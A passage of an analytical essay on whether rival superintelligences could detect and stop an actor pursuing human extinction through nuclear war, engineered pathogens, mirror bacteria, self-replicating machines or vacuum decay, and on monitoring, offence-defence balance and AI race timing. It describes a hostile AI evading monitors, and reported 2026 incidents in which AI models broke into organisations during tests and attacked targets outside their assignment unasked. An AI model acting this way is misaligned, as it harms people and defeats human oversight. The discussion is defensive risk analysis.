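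| Mirror bacteria | One very advanced laboratory | Growth in people, animals, plants, soil and water | Uncertain; perhaps people in sealed shelters, and machines | Sound biochemical reasoning, but no mirror cell exists |
| Self-replicating machines | Whoever builds the first one | Copying, with material from the surroundings | Uncertain; probably the AI that controls them | Living cells show that replication works; no such machine exists |
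| Atmospheric ignition | One bomb | Fusion of nitrogen in the air | Almost nothing on Earth | Calculations and over 2,000 nuclear tests count against it |
| Vacuum decay | One experiment, if it is possible at all | A bubble that grows at nearly the speed of light | Nothing within its reach, including AI | Some theories allow it; cosmic rays suggest that colliders cannot cause it |

### Nuclear war

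Rain soon washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere, but smoke that reaches the stratosphere can stay there for years and spread around the world. A war between two countries could therefore ruin harvests in all the others. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine*, modelled six wars that put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. The simulated wars lowered surface temperatures by 1 to 16 °C, according to Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine*. The researchers simulated the effect on major crops and wild-caught fish, then estimated how many people the remaining food could keep alive if international trade stopped.

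CBS News reports that the smallest nuclear war modeled by Xia and colleagues would involve about 100 weapons and kill 27 million people directly, and that another 255 million would starve within two years. The largest would involve 4,400 weapons, mostly American and Russian, and kill 360 million people directly and more than 5 billion through famine. Xia and colleagues also estimate that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people if it produced enough soot.

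Other scientists expect much less soot. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites a group led by Jon Reisner, whose models also spread the soot less widely and show milder effects on the climate. An American expert committee reviewed the chain from explosion to famine for the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), and found large uncertainties about what would burn, how much soot the fires would make and how high the smoke would rise. Modern cities may not burn as cities did in the 1940s. The committee also thought that states would probably use about half of their arsenals, and its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as Xia's. But it did no modelling of its own, so it did not settle which group is right.

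Nobody can test a nuclear winter, and the models may overstate or understate the harm. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, a study of how New Zealand could feed itself, points out that Xia's model ignores crop damage from the extra ultraviolet light after a nuclear war. But people would also adapt. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* examines how people could eat a balanced diet after a war that released 150 million tonnes of soot, by turning to foods that withstand the loss of sunlight.

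Even in Xia's worst case, more than 2 billion people are still alive after two years. In 1950 Szilard proposed adding cobalt to hydrogen bombs to increase their fallout, and calculated that a small number could make the whole world uninhabitable. As far as anyone knows, no state has built a cobalt bomb, and Nielsen doubts that such bombs would be as destructive as Szilard expected. Since two governments can cause devastation in Bostrom's sense through nuclear war, nuclear war comes close to refuting the part-whole assumption for devastation, but probably not for extinction. The larger danger may be a second threat during the recovery, when, as ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note, the world would be much less able to respond. A deliberate attacker could create that threat.

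### Engineered pandemics

Starting an epidemic takes far less than a state's resources, because infected people spread the pathogen. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1 and 5 percent of the world's population. In the worst case on record, European diseases reached the Americas and, by one estimate that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite, killed 90 percent of the indigenous population, which still left a tenth alive. Those diseases were far less deadly in Europe, where people had long been exposed to them. This supports Nielsen's point that vulnerability depends on the state of the world, and it shows how much worse a pathogen can be when nobody has immunity.

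To cause extinction, a disease would have to reach almost everyone and kill or sterilise nearly all of them. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of a natural pandemic that could do this alone. An engineered pandemic might avoid some of the limits on natural ones. The review describes a "wildfire" scenario, in which disease disrupts food, water, power and policing, and a "stealth" scenario, in which an infection without early symptoms reaches most of humanity before anyone reacts. The stealth scenario is the more serious threat to the argument that rival superintelligences would prevent total destruction, because the rivals would have to find the pathogen before people fell ill.

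Experts disagree widely about the odds that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie called the chance extremely low, though they did not rule it out. The philosopher Toby Ord put it at 1 in 30 over the next century, which critics consider too high. These estimates are judgements, since no pathogen has ever come close to killing everyone.

The number of people needed to launch an attack depends partly on AI. Nielsen describes research led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which found that a few hundred dollars of retraining made an open language model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic pathogen. Making a working weapon would still require much more than helpful text, including someone to do the laboratory work. A superintelligence that controlled its own laboratories would not need a human team.

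### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shapes of these molecules, and the viruses that attack bacteria also depend on those shapes. A bacterium with every molecule reversed might therefore face little immune resistance in a body and few natural enemies outside it.

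In December 2024 a group of leading biologists called in *Science* for a halt to research aimed at making mirror bacteria. They warned of risks "of unprecedented scope and scale" (quoted by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins) because the bacteria might infect people, animals and plants. The warning carried extra weight because some of the signatories had worked towards mirror cells. In 2025 scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss how early in the research to stop. The right stopping point is not obvious, because mirror-image proteins cannot reproduce and may make good drugs, but the tools for making them could also help someone build a mirror cell.

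Isolation would protect people less well from mirror bacteria than it does in a pandemic. An infection that passes only between humans cannot reach an island that nobody visits, but a bacterium that lives in soil, water and animals might. Mirror bacteria could also destroy crops, so people who never caught the infection might starve. Of the biological candidates, mirror bacteria come closest to reaching everyone before people can adapt.

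A mirror bacterium is still hypothetical. Nobody has yet built even an ordinary bacterium from scratch, and the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria thought one was probably at least a decade away. It would have trouble digesting much of the food around it, because most of that food has the wrong handedness, and some antibiotics might still kill it. It might also grow too slowly to be a threat. This is difficult to test safely, because the decisive experiment would be to make one.

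### Self-replicating machines

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described microscopic machines that copy themselves from whatever material surrounds them. He also discussed the danger that they would multiply out of control, known as the "gray goo problem". If one machine had the mass of a bacterium, about 10^−15 kilograms, 100 doublings would produce about 10^15 kilograms of machines, roughly the dry mass of all life on Earth. At one doubling an hour, that would take just over four days.

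But the same arithmetic applies to bacteria. *Escherichia coli* can double every 20 minutes in ideal conditions, so the descendants of a single cell could in theory outweigh the rest of life within a day and a half. In practice the bacteria soon run out of food, their waste builds up and other organisms eat them. Machines would face similar limits on energy and raw materials, and the heat they gave off might reveal them. But the machines might escape predators and digest things that no organism can, just as mirror bacteria might.

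In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that nanotechnology does not need machines that copy themselves in the open, because machines fixed inside a factory can make useful products more efficiently. Runaway replication would then be unlikely to happen by accident, but someone could still design it deliberately. Living cells prove that tiny replicators are possible, but not that a much better one could exist.

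### Physics disasters

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, worried that the heat of a nuclear explosion might start a fusion reaction in the surrounding air or water. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the project's scientists, ordered calculations, which indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite. The first bomb test confirmed this in July 1945. A 1946 report concluded that the much larger bombs then in prospect would not ignite the atmosphere either, because air that hot radiates energy away faster than nitrogen fusion can replace it, so the reaction dies out.

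The scientists did make a serious mistake in predicting the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb they tested on Bikini Atoll in 1954. They expected 6 megatons, or at most 8, but it yielded 15. The bomb contained two forms of lithium, and they had assumed that only lithium-6 would contribute to the explosion, but lithium-7 did too. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom points out that human history would have ended in 1945 if the error had instead been in the calculation of whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

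The two calculations were not equally difficult, so one mistake does not show that the other was likely to be wrong. Castle Bravo does show why a tiny calculated risk needs a correction for the chance that the calculation is wrong:

*total risk = (chance the analysis is right × risk if it is right) + (chance it is wrong × risk if it is wrong)*

Suppose an analysis puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The total risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw.

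Competition can lead people who want the world to survive to risk destroying it. Bostrom imagines a variation in which careful calculations left a 1 percent chance that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and another ten years of study would have settled the question. The project's leaders would have wanted to wait, but they might have taken the chance because they feared that Hitler might get the bomb first.

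A particle collider could conceivably trigger vacuum decay. Empty space might not be in its lowest possible energy state. If an experiment pushed a tiny region into a lower state, that region might grow at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached without warning, including humans and AI systems.

The main reassurance comes from cosmic rays, particles from space that collide at much higher energies than our machines can produce. They have collided for billions of years without destroying anything that astronomers can see. For vacuum decay, this evidence has the same weakness as any argument from survival, since nobody would be left in a region where it had happened. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom got around this problem by using the date of Earth's formation. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster reached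 them. Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, which suggests these disasters happen in any one place less than once in a billion years.

Their result covers vacuum decay from natural causes and from any experiment whose conditions have already occurred in nature. A superintelligence might create conditions that have never occurred. But the usual theories put the risk from present experiments at zero, and nobody knows how to build a device that would trigger decay. Vacuum decay belongs on the list because nothing on Earth could survive it, but there is no good reason to think anyone could cause it.

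### The case for survival

As far as anyone now knows, none of these methods would reliably kill everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins call extinction "a very high bar", even for several disasters combined. Humans live in deserts, on remote islands and in the Arctic, and they can recognise and respond to threats. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave about 800,000 alive. In 1918 American Samoa closed its port to keep influenza out and recorded no deaths from it, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people.

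Even a superintelligence cannot send a signal faster than light or get more energy from a fuel than it contains, and it would still need experiments to learn how an unfamiliar organism behaves. Blowing the planet apart would take about 2 × 10^32 joules, more than 300 billion years of humanity's current energy use, so brute force is impractical for now. An attacker with modest resources therefore has to rely on something that multiplies, or on energy already stored in the world.

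These are good reasons to doubt that a single mistake or a lone fanatic could cause extinction today, but weaker reasons to doubt that a hostile superintelligence could. The 800,000 survivors are safe only if the attack is over, and an AI with robots could look for them or release something else. It could also combine methods, using one to destroy the food supply and another to infect people who gather to share what is left. Scattered survivors might never rebuild civilisation, which also counts as total destruction.

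The known laws of physics rule out some methods, but they don't clearly rule out an extremely lethal pathogen or a mirror bacterium that spreads. If the part-whole assumption refers to extinction, it is probably still true for human groups acting alone with today's technology. It is much less secure for an actor that can do decades of biological research quickly and keep going after the first attack. Relying on it in a world of superintelligences would require an argument that covers methods nobody has thought of yet, and there is no such argument from biology or physics.

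### Settlements beyond Earth

So far "the whole" has meant the people on one planet. If a settlement on Mars could feed itself, make its own spare parts and raise children, killing everyone on Earth would no longer destroy humanity. The trip takes months, so symptoms of an infection would usually appear on the way, and nuclear winter on Earth would not dim the sunlight on Mars. No such settlement exists. Astronauts depend on supplies from Earth, and a base that needed those supplies would not survive if everyone on Earth died.

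Distance protects people from some methods much better than from others. Mirror bacteria could travel in cargo before anyone knew they existed. A hostile AI could send a copy of itself to Mars by radio in less than half an hour if it found a computer there to run on. Vacuum decay would reach every settlement in the solar system within hours, and people would escape it only if they were so far away that the expansion of the universe kept it from ever reaching them.

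Spreading into space would also give people new weapons. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that a technology able to steer asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it. A civilization with many space settlements would be harder to destroy with a pathogen, but each settlement with powerful rockets could threaten the others.

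## Whether rivals would detect a destructive project in time

If some method of total destruction exists, rivals can stop an attacker only if they notice early enough what it is doing. In the earlier example of five superintelligences, the rivals spotted A's pathogen on day 15 and finished their response ten days too late. They needed to spot it by day 5, and preferably before A released it.

### What rivals could observe

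A weapons project usually passes through five stages, and each leaves different traces.

| Stage | What rivals could observe | Why they might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A data centre's electricity use, heat and network traffic | Harmless research looks the same from outside |
| Materials | Purchases of DNA, chemicals, uranium or equipment | Most biological supplies have ordinary uses, and a buyer can split orders |
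| Construction | A laboratory's staff, waste and power use | A small laboratory resembles thousands of others |
| Testing | Sick animals, accidental infections, explosions | Simulations can replace some tests |
| Release | Illness, traces in sewage, heat from machines | Symptoms may appear late, when the damage is already under way |

Design is the hardest stage to observe. Suppose A runs a data centre with a million chips and uses a thousand of them to design its pathogen. Satellites could photograph the building and measure its heat, but the project would account for only 0.1 percent of the computing, and rivals could not tell from outside whether A was working on a pathogen or a vaccine. They could inspect the computations if A let them in, but they would then see A's other secrets too. Otherwise they would have to break into A's computers or find an informer.

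Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* explains that the later stages of a nuclear weapons project are much easier to monitor than those of a biological one. Ordinary people have no reason to trade in uranium or do anything resembling a nuclear test, so inspectors can watch for both without intruding on private life. But a dangerous pathogen could be made in a small laboratory with general-purpose equipment, and an inspector might have to examine individual molecules to tell this work from harmless research.

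Tests and accidents can expose a secret programme, but rivals may not be sure what they have seen. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western intelligence agencies suspected a weapons accident, but Russia's president did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

Rivals also need to know what to look for. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin. Flyorov understood the silence because he had studied fission himself, and someone from another field could have missed it. B might likewise recognise A's preparations if it had already thought of A's method. Otherwise, it wouldn't know which purchases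 or experiments were suspicious.

B could instead investigate anything unusual, but this would produce false alarms. If it watches a million laboratories and wrongly suspects one in a thousand each year, it has to investigate about 1,000 harmless laboratories to find the one that belongs to A. A superintelligence could handle many more investigations than a human agency, provided the laboratories let it in.

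### The attacker's dilemma

In October 1984 the IRA bombed the Brighton hotel where Margaret Thatcher was staying. She survived, and the group announced that it had "only to be lucky once", while its targets would have to be lucky always. Computer security has a similar idea called the "defender's dilemma", which is that a defender has to close every gap because an intruder needs to find only one.

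The security specialist David Bianco reversed this as the "attacker's dilemma". An intruder who has to take many steps must stay hidden at every one of them, while the defender needs to notice only one. Richard Bejtlich, another security specialist, had made much the same argument in 2009, and he added that a bigger intrusion is more likely to attract someone's attention. This is probably the best reason to expect rivals to detect a destructive project. If each stage carries the same independent risk of detection, then

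*chance of staying hidden = (1 − chance of detection at each stage)^(number of stages)*

A project with 20 stages and a 10 percent chance of detection at each has about a 12 percent chance of staying hidden, because 0.9^20 is about 0.12. More observers make detection more likely. If four rivals each have an independent 10 percent chance of detecting the project at every stage, its chance of escaping all of them falls to about 0.02 percent.

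But the result depends heavily on the number of stages. A project with five stages stays hidden from a single rival 59 percent of the time. If a weapon is released after the first 15 of the 20 stages, detection in the last 5 comes too late to prevent the release, and the project reaches that point undetected about 21 percent of the time. An intelligent attacker would look for a method with few visible stages, and it could combine or skip some stages that a human team would need.

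Monitoring may also fail at every stage for the same reason. Suppose all the rivals use the same monitoring software, and there is a 50 percent chance that A knows of a flaw that hides its whole project. If A knows of no flaw, the rivals have a 20 percent chance of detecting the project at each stage. The average chance of detection at each stage is still 10 percent, but the project stays hidden through all 20 stages about 51 percent of the time. Adding more rivals with the same software cannot bring this below 50 percent.

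The historical evidence for the attacker's dilemma is mixed. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Most of the programme's work stayed secret for well over a decade, until Vladimir Pasechnik, a biologist who directed one of its institutes, defected in 1989 and revealed its true scale to Western governments. An AI that uses robots has no employees who might defect, although it may depend on other AI systems that could.

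The risk of being caught can also discourage an attacker from starting. The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell studied "covert adversaries", who cheat only when they expect to get away with it. If an attacker has a 12 percent chance of staying hidden, and detection always means failure, attacking is worthwhile only if success is worth more than about seven times what the attacker would lose by getting caught. This assumes that someone survives to punish the attacker and that the attacker cares about punishment. An AI with copies hidden beyond its rivals' reach would lose less by getting caught.

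### Waste heat from self-replicating machines

Self-copying machines would be easier to notice the faster they worked, because rapid construction produces heat. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) calculated how quickly such machines could turn all life on Earth into copies of themselves, a process he calls "ecophagy".

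He estimated that the smallest plausible machine would contain about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. If copying speed were the only limit, one machine's descendants could consume the biosphere in a little over two hours. Wind would take about a month to spread them around the world from one site, but an attacker who released them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites could cut this to about six hours.

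Heat is a much tighter limit. Freitas assumes that making each kilogram of machines releases 100 million joules. In the last doubling, machines that have already consumed half the biosphere consume the other half. Earth can get rid of the heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to warm up to radiate more:

*time for the last doubling = heat released ÷ (heat Earth radiates at the higher temperature − heat from the Sun)*

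In his calculation, the machines release about 5 × 10^23 joules. If Earth warms by 4 °C, it radiates about 10^16 watts more than it receives from the Sun, so the last doubling takes about 5 × 10^7 seconds, or roughly 20 months. Faster machines would make Earth hotter, and finishing the last doubling in about 12 days would heat the surface to the boiling point of water.

Freitas considered 4 °C of warming close to the level climate scientists would notice immediately. He recommended that satellites continuously scan Earth's surface for hot spots. He concluded that vigilant monitoring could give early warning in every scenario he examined.

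This conclusion depends on how efficient the machines are. Freitas cites an estimate by Drexler that a nearly ideal process might release only 100,000 joules per kilogram, a thousandth of the figure used to calculate the 20 months. The last doubling would then take about 14 hours with the same warming. Nobody knows how to design a machine that efficient, but a superintelligence might work it out.

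McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, objected that the machines would not need to digest everything they killed. They could make copies from a tenth of the living matter and cut up or store the rest, which might let them spread ten times faster without giving off more heat. A message in the mailing-list discussion *Freitas on Gray Goo* added that temperature monitoring might fail if an attacker scattered the machines widely before they began to multiply.

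One of Freitas's own scenarios also leaves little time. "Gray dust" would be airborne machines that use sunlight and build copies from the carbon in the air until they block out the Sun. He calculated that they would reach 1 percent of full coverage in less than two days, when instruments that measure sunlight could detect them. Full coverage would follow about 3.5 hours later. If better dust monitors could detect the machines at a millionth of the 1 percent level, his growth rate implies a warning of about 14 hours, only four times as long, because the machines multiply exponentially.

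Freitas thought a malicious attack would be harder to deal with than an accident. The machines could multiply quietly, stop at a chosen number and then all begin to destroy living things. To catch them while they were still multiplying, he imagined about 10^21 microscopic robots inspecting every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. Together the robots would take up only about 1,000 cubic metres, but someone would have to build them and put them everywhere beforehand, including inside people.

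### Pathogens in sewage

People infected with a virus often shed its genetic material into the sewers, whether or not they feel ill. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sewage sample, so it can detect a virus that nobody was looking for. Because it doesn't depend on patients visiting a doctor, it is one of the few existing defences against a "stealth" pathogen that spreads before it causes symptoms.

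An American network called CASPER already looks for pathogens by sequencing the genetic material in wastewater. According to *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States*, it collected 1,206 samples between December 2023 and December 2025 at 27 sites, which serve 13 million people. SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity organisation that works with the network, reports that the network identified a single case of measles in an area of more than a million people. However, SecureBio does not yet know how many cases the network missed. The network's fastest result took seven days from collecting a sample to notifying health officials. If cases of an infection double every four days, they more than triple in that time. SecureBio thinks it can cut the delay to five days, and eventually to three with enough investment.

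Finding one case of a known disease does not mean that the network could reliably detect a new one so early. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, estimated how much sequencing a single site would need. They used data from earlier sewage studies and estimates of how many local people had each virus to calculate what fraction of the genetic fragments would come from a virus at a given level of infection. They counted a virus as detected once 100 of its fragments had been sequenced.

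Grimm and colleagues estimate that detecting a virus like SARS-CoV-2 in sewage by the time 1 percent of people had caught it would cost between $144,000 and $11.8 million a year, depending on which of three studies they used. Detecting it at 0.01 percent would cost between about $2 million and more than $1 billion a year. Differences in the sewers and in the laboratories' methods probably account for much of this range. In two of the studies, the laboratories had also used probes that capture fragments of selected viruses, which reduced the annual cost at 0.01 percent to $69,100 in one and $287,000 in the other. But Grimm and colleagues warn that such probes may make it harder to detect a virus the probes were not designed for, and an attacker could choose such a virus.

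A monitoring system that has collected 100 fragments of an unknown virus must also recognise that they are dangerous. One method looks for places where a known virus's genetic code suddenly gives way to something else, which suggests that somebody has altered it. In simulations of a system that would cost about $1.5 million a year, the median alarm came after 0.2 percent of people in the monitored areas had caught an engineered virus that sheds like SARS-CoV-2. If cases doubled every four days and nothing slowed the epidemic, it could go from 0.2 percent of a population to half of it in about a month. In the example of the five superintelligences, making and distributing a treatment takes 30 days.

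False alarms limit how sensitive such a system can be. In a trial on 35 billion pairs of fragments from real sewage, the software flagged 14 suspicious joins when set to report a join only after it appeared twice. Thirteen were false alarms, and the other came from a harmless engineered sequence. When set to report every join the first time it appeared, the software flagged about 12,000, far too many for people to check. SecureBio says AI models have already reduced its reviewers' workload by about 80 percent. But if every country came to rely on the same few models, a flaw in one could cause many countries to miss a threat at the same time.

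The 0.2 percent figure covers only people in the monitored areas. An epidemic that began elsewhere could infect many more people before it reached a monitored sewer, and an attacker who knew which areas were monitored could start it in several unmonitored cities. SecureBio's *Piloting a promising approach to pathogen early warning* explains that some respiratory viruses leave very little genetic material in sewage, so SecureBio's researchers also collect nasal swabs in Boston. Standard sequencing uses natural enzymes, which cannot copy mirror-image DNA, so it might miss a mirror bacterium altogether.

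Superintelligent rivals could do much better than this. Monitoring 1,000 sites at $2 million each would cost $2 billion a year, which many governments could afford today. More sequencing would reveal a familiar kind of virus earlier but would not detect a pathogen that leaves nothing in the samples.

### Detection delays in 2026

Recent incidents give some idea of how long an AI system's unauthorised actions can take to come to light. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured security tests. The earliest test took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure. Outsiders may also learn of an attack before the developer knows that its system was involved. Hugging Face, an AI company, disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

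A disclosure date shows when the public found out, and the company may have known earlier. These intrusions also happened during tests, with no rival superintelligence watching. B might catch in minutes what takes people weeks, but A would also be better at hiding what it did, and the incidents don't show whether detection or concealment would improve more. Still, they make it unwise to assume that an AI's operator will promptly know what it has done or promptly tell others.

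### The multipolar active shield

Rivals might detect more if they agreed to monitor one another. Duettmann (2024), in *Gaming the Future*, favours decentralised defence, in which many parties cross-check each other. The original book, co-written with Mark Miller and Christine Peterson, describes a "multipolar active shield" in its chapter on physical threats. This network of sensors and defensive machines would detect attacks and respond to them.

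In a world of five superintelligences, each would use sensors to watch the others' laboratories and their parts of the shield. If one used its defensive machines to attack someone, the other four could combine to shut those machines down. Foresight Institute describes the components as mutually suspicious, so the system does not depend on any one of them being honest.

This would require an extraordinary amount of surveillance, perhaps including private homes, because people might one day make dangerous weapons in a small building. To protect privacy, the sensors would encrypt what they record, and software would reveal it only if it matched signs of weapons work that everyone had agreed on in advance. The chapter compares this to a bomb-sniffing dog, which reacts to explosives and reveals nothing else about a bag. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the data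 behind it, might let each party show that its software follows the rules.

An earlier, similar attempt failed for political reasons. William Binney, an official at the American National Security Agency, developed a prototype called ThinThread that would decrypt a person's data only after a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The agency cancelled it and adopted a system without those protections.

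Even with good cryptography, the parties would have trouble trusting one another. They could see if one of them used force, but a component that secretly passed on private data might leave no visible sign. Sensor readings can also be false, and cryptography can prove that software processed a reading correctly but not that the reading matches what happened in the laboratory. A party could tamper with the sensors in its own buildings, or work somewhere that had none. A list of signs of weapons work, agreed in advance, would cover only methods that somebody had already thought of.

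Superintelligences that stay safe by hiding, as Wenger expects, would also have a strong reason not to join the shield. If they all joined anyway, and the shield could reliably overrule any member, they would in effect have formed a singleton.

Building the shield could start a war. Sensors and machines that can stop an attack anywhere could also help their owner take over, so each side would fear that another might deploy them first and would have a reason to strike before then. Foresight Institute would like all parties to deploy the shield at the same time, but admits it has no simple answer to the danger that one moves early.

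## Whether a detected attack could be stopped

In 1944 Germany attacked London with two new weapons. The V-1 was a small pilotless aircraft that took about 20 minutes to reach London from the French coast, and by late August British guns and fighters were shooting down most of those that approached. The V-2 was a rocket that landed about five minutes after launch, travelling faster than sound. British radar could sometimes detect a launch, but nobody shot down a V-2 in flight. The attacks ended in March 1945, when the Allied advance forced the launch crews to withdraw.

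Rivals might detect a superintelligence's attack but be unable to stop it. Whether they can depends on the weapon, how much they have already spent on defence, and how quickly they can act.

### The offence-defence balance

Political scientists use the term "offence-defence balance" for how easy it is to attack compared with defending. The idea comes from the study of land wars. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, wrote that attackers have the advantage when it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He suggested measuring the balance by how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of defence, or by how much a country gains by striking first. If it takes $3 million of attacking forces to overcome $1 million of defending forces, defenders have a large advantage.

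Van Evera's *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* suggests another measure, the chance that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with comparable resources. This suits a multipolar world, where rivals have comparable power by definition. The equivalent for total destruction is the chance that one actor could destroy everyone if its rivals put as much effort into defence as it puts into attack.

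In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked how the balance changes when both sides invest more. Their answer matters here because superintelligence would greatly increase the effort both attackers and defenders could make.

One of their examples concerns "zero-days", which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, the attacker looks hard enough to find *A* of them, and the defender looks hard enough to find and fix *D*. If each side finds flaws at random, and neither *A* nor *D* is larger than *N*, then

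*average number of zero-days = A × (N − D)/N*

The fraction is the share of flaws that the defender misses. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Average number of zero-days | Chance of at least one zero-day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 99.2% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 97.8% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

The middle column shows the pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe. Extra effort helps the attacker at first, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws, but later it helps the defender, because few flaws are left to fix. The last column uses the same assumptions, but its results are less encouraging. If one flaw is enough to cause a catastrophe, a defender who has fixed nine out of ten flaws is still exposed 90 percent of the time.

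Real software differs from the model in ways that could help either side. Programmers keep adding new flaws, so defenders have to fix them faster than they appear. But if attackers and defenders use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders.

More investment eventually favours defenders if they can win at any point they fully protect and can fully protect every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets the second condition, because interceptors would get in one another's way long before there were enough to cover the whole target. Suppose each missile faces one interceptor that works 90 percent of the time, and every missile that gets through hits its target. Ten missiles then produce one hit on average, and 1,000 missiles produce 100. If the missiles carry nuclear warheads, the defender is much worse off in the second case, despite having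 100 times as many interceptors.

They leave attacks with pathogens for later research, but their reasoning suggests that defenders have a better chance of guarding every route of infection than of preparing for every possible pathogen. There are far too many possible pathogens to prepare a vaccine against each one, but they can reach people in only a few ways, such as through air, water, food, touch and insect bites.

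### A model of timing

Even a defence that would work may arrive too late. In a draft paper on the "polarity problem", the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether the first powerful AI system would disable its rivals before they could protect themselves. They reduce the contest to four lengths of time:

- **Takeoff time** runs from a system's creation until it is acting freely and is able to plan an attack or a defence.
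- **Attack time** is how long the leading system then needs to plan and carry out an attack.
- **Defence time** is how long the second system needs, after its own takeoff, to put a defence in place.
- **Lag time** is how long after the leader the second system begins its takeoff.

Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the attack comes after the takeoff time plus the attack time. The second system starts later, so its defence is ready only after the lag time, the takeoff time and the defence time. Both sums include the takeoff time, which cancels out, and the attacker wins if

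*attack time < lag time + defence time*

Suppose the leader needs 30 days to attack, the second system lags by 15 days and a defence takes 3 days. The defence is ready after 18 days, 12 days before the attack. If the lag is 60 days and an attack takes 6, the leader finishes its attack before the second system can start its defence. A defender that works as fast as the attacker still loses, because it starts later.

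Nobody knows these times in advance, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also give each one an average and a spread. In the 30-day example, with a standard deviation of three days for the attack and the lag and one day for the defence, the leader has about a 0.3 percent chance of winning. In the 60-day example, the chance is close to 100 percent.

The roles can also be reversed. If the leader defends and the second system attacks, the attack succeeds only if

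*lag time + attack time < defence time*

A long lag therefore helps whichever side is ahead, whether that is a system defending people or the attacker.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a multipolar world. If each AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, a single dominant AI gives humanity about a 10 percent chance of a good outcome, whereas in a large population of AIs, about a tenth would be on humanity's side. But those AIs can protect people from a destructive method only if they can stop the rest from using it. The two philosophers recognise that humans could die as bystanders in a war between AIs.

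Their simplified model gives every system the same takeoff, attack and defence times, although safety precautions might slow an aligned system down. Only these times determine who wins, so luck and differences in strength have no effect. The systems act once, without knowing what the others have decided, and they never bargain. The model also assumes that a completed defence blocks every later attack. This assumption comes from cyber security, but the philosophers think a conflict between AIs and humans would be more like a conventional war.

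Letting the attacker choose between methods is one of two changes that would bring the model closer to the problem of total destruction. A fast defence against one method may achieve little if the attacker can use another. Suppose A could use a computer attack that takes 100 days to prepare, a pathogen that takes 150 or self-copying machines that take 200. If its rivals need 80 days to prepare a defence against the computer attack, 120 against the pathogen and 250 against the machines, they can stop the computer attack and the pathogen but not the machines, so A will choose the machines.

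A pathogen also changes how much additional defenders help. In the original model, a system trying to be the only survivor has to disable every rival, so it must divide its resources among those attacks. A single pathogen can threaten everyone at once, so A only needs to finish before the fastest rival has protected people. Adding rivals still helps if one of them is faster than the rest, but it helps much less if they all have to wait for the same vaccine factories.

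### Cyber security

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into and control. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The result is therefore better evidence of what such a model could do to a poorly guarded network than to a well-guarded one.

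In September the Institute reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber activity switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model completed a simulated attack through a software supplier on targets outside its assignment, without being asked. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs.

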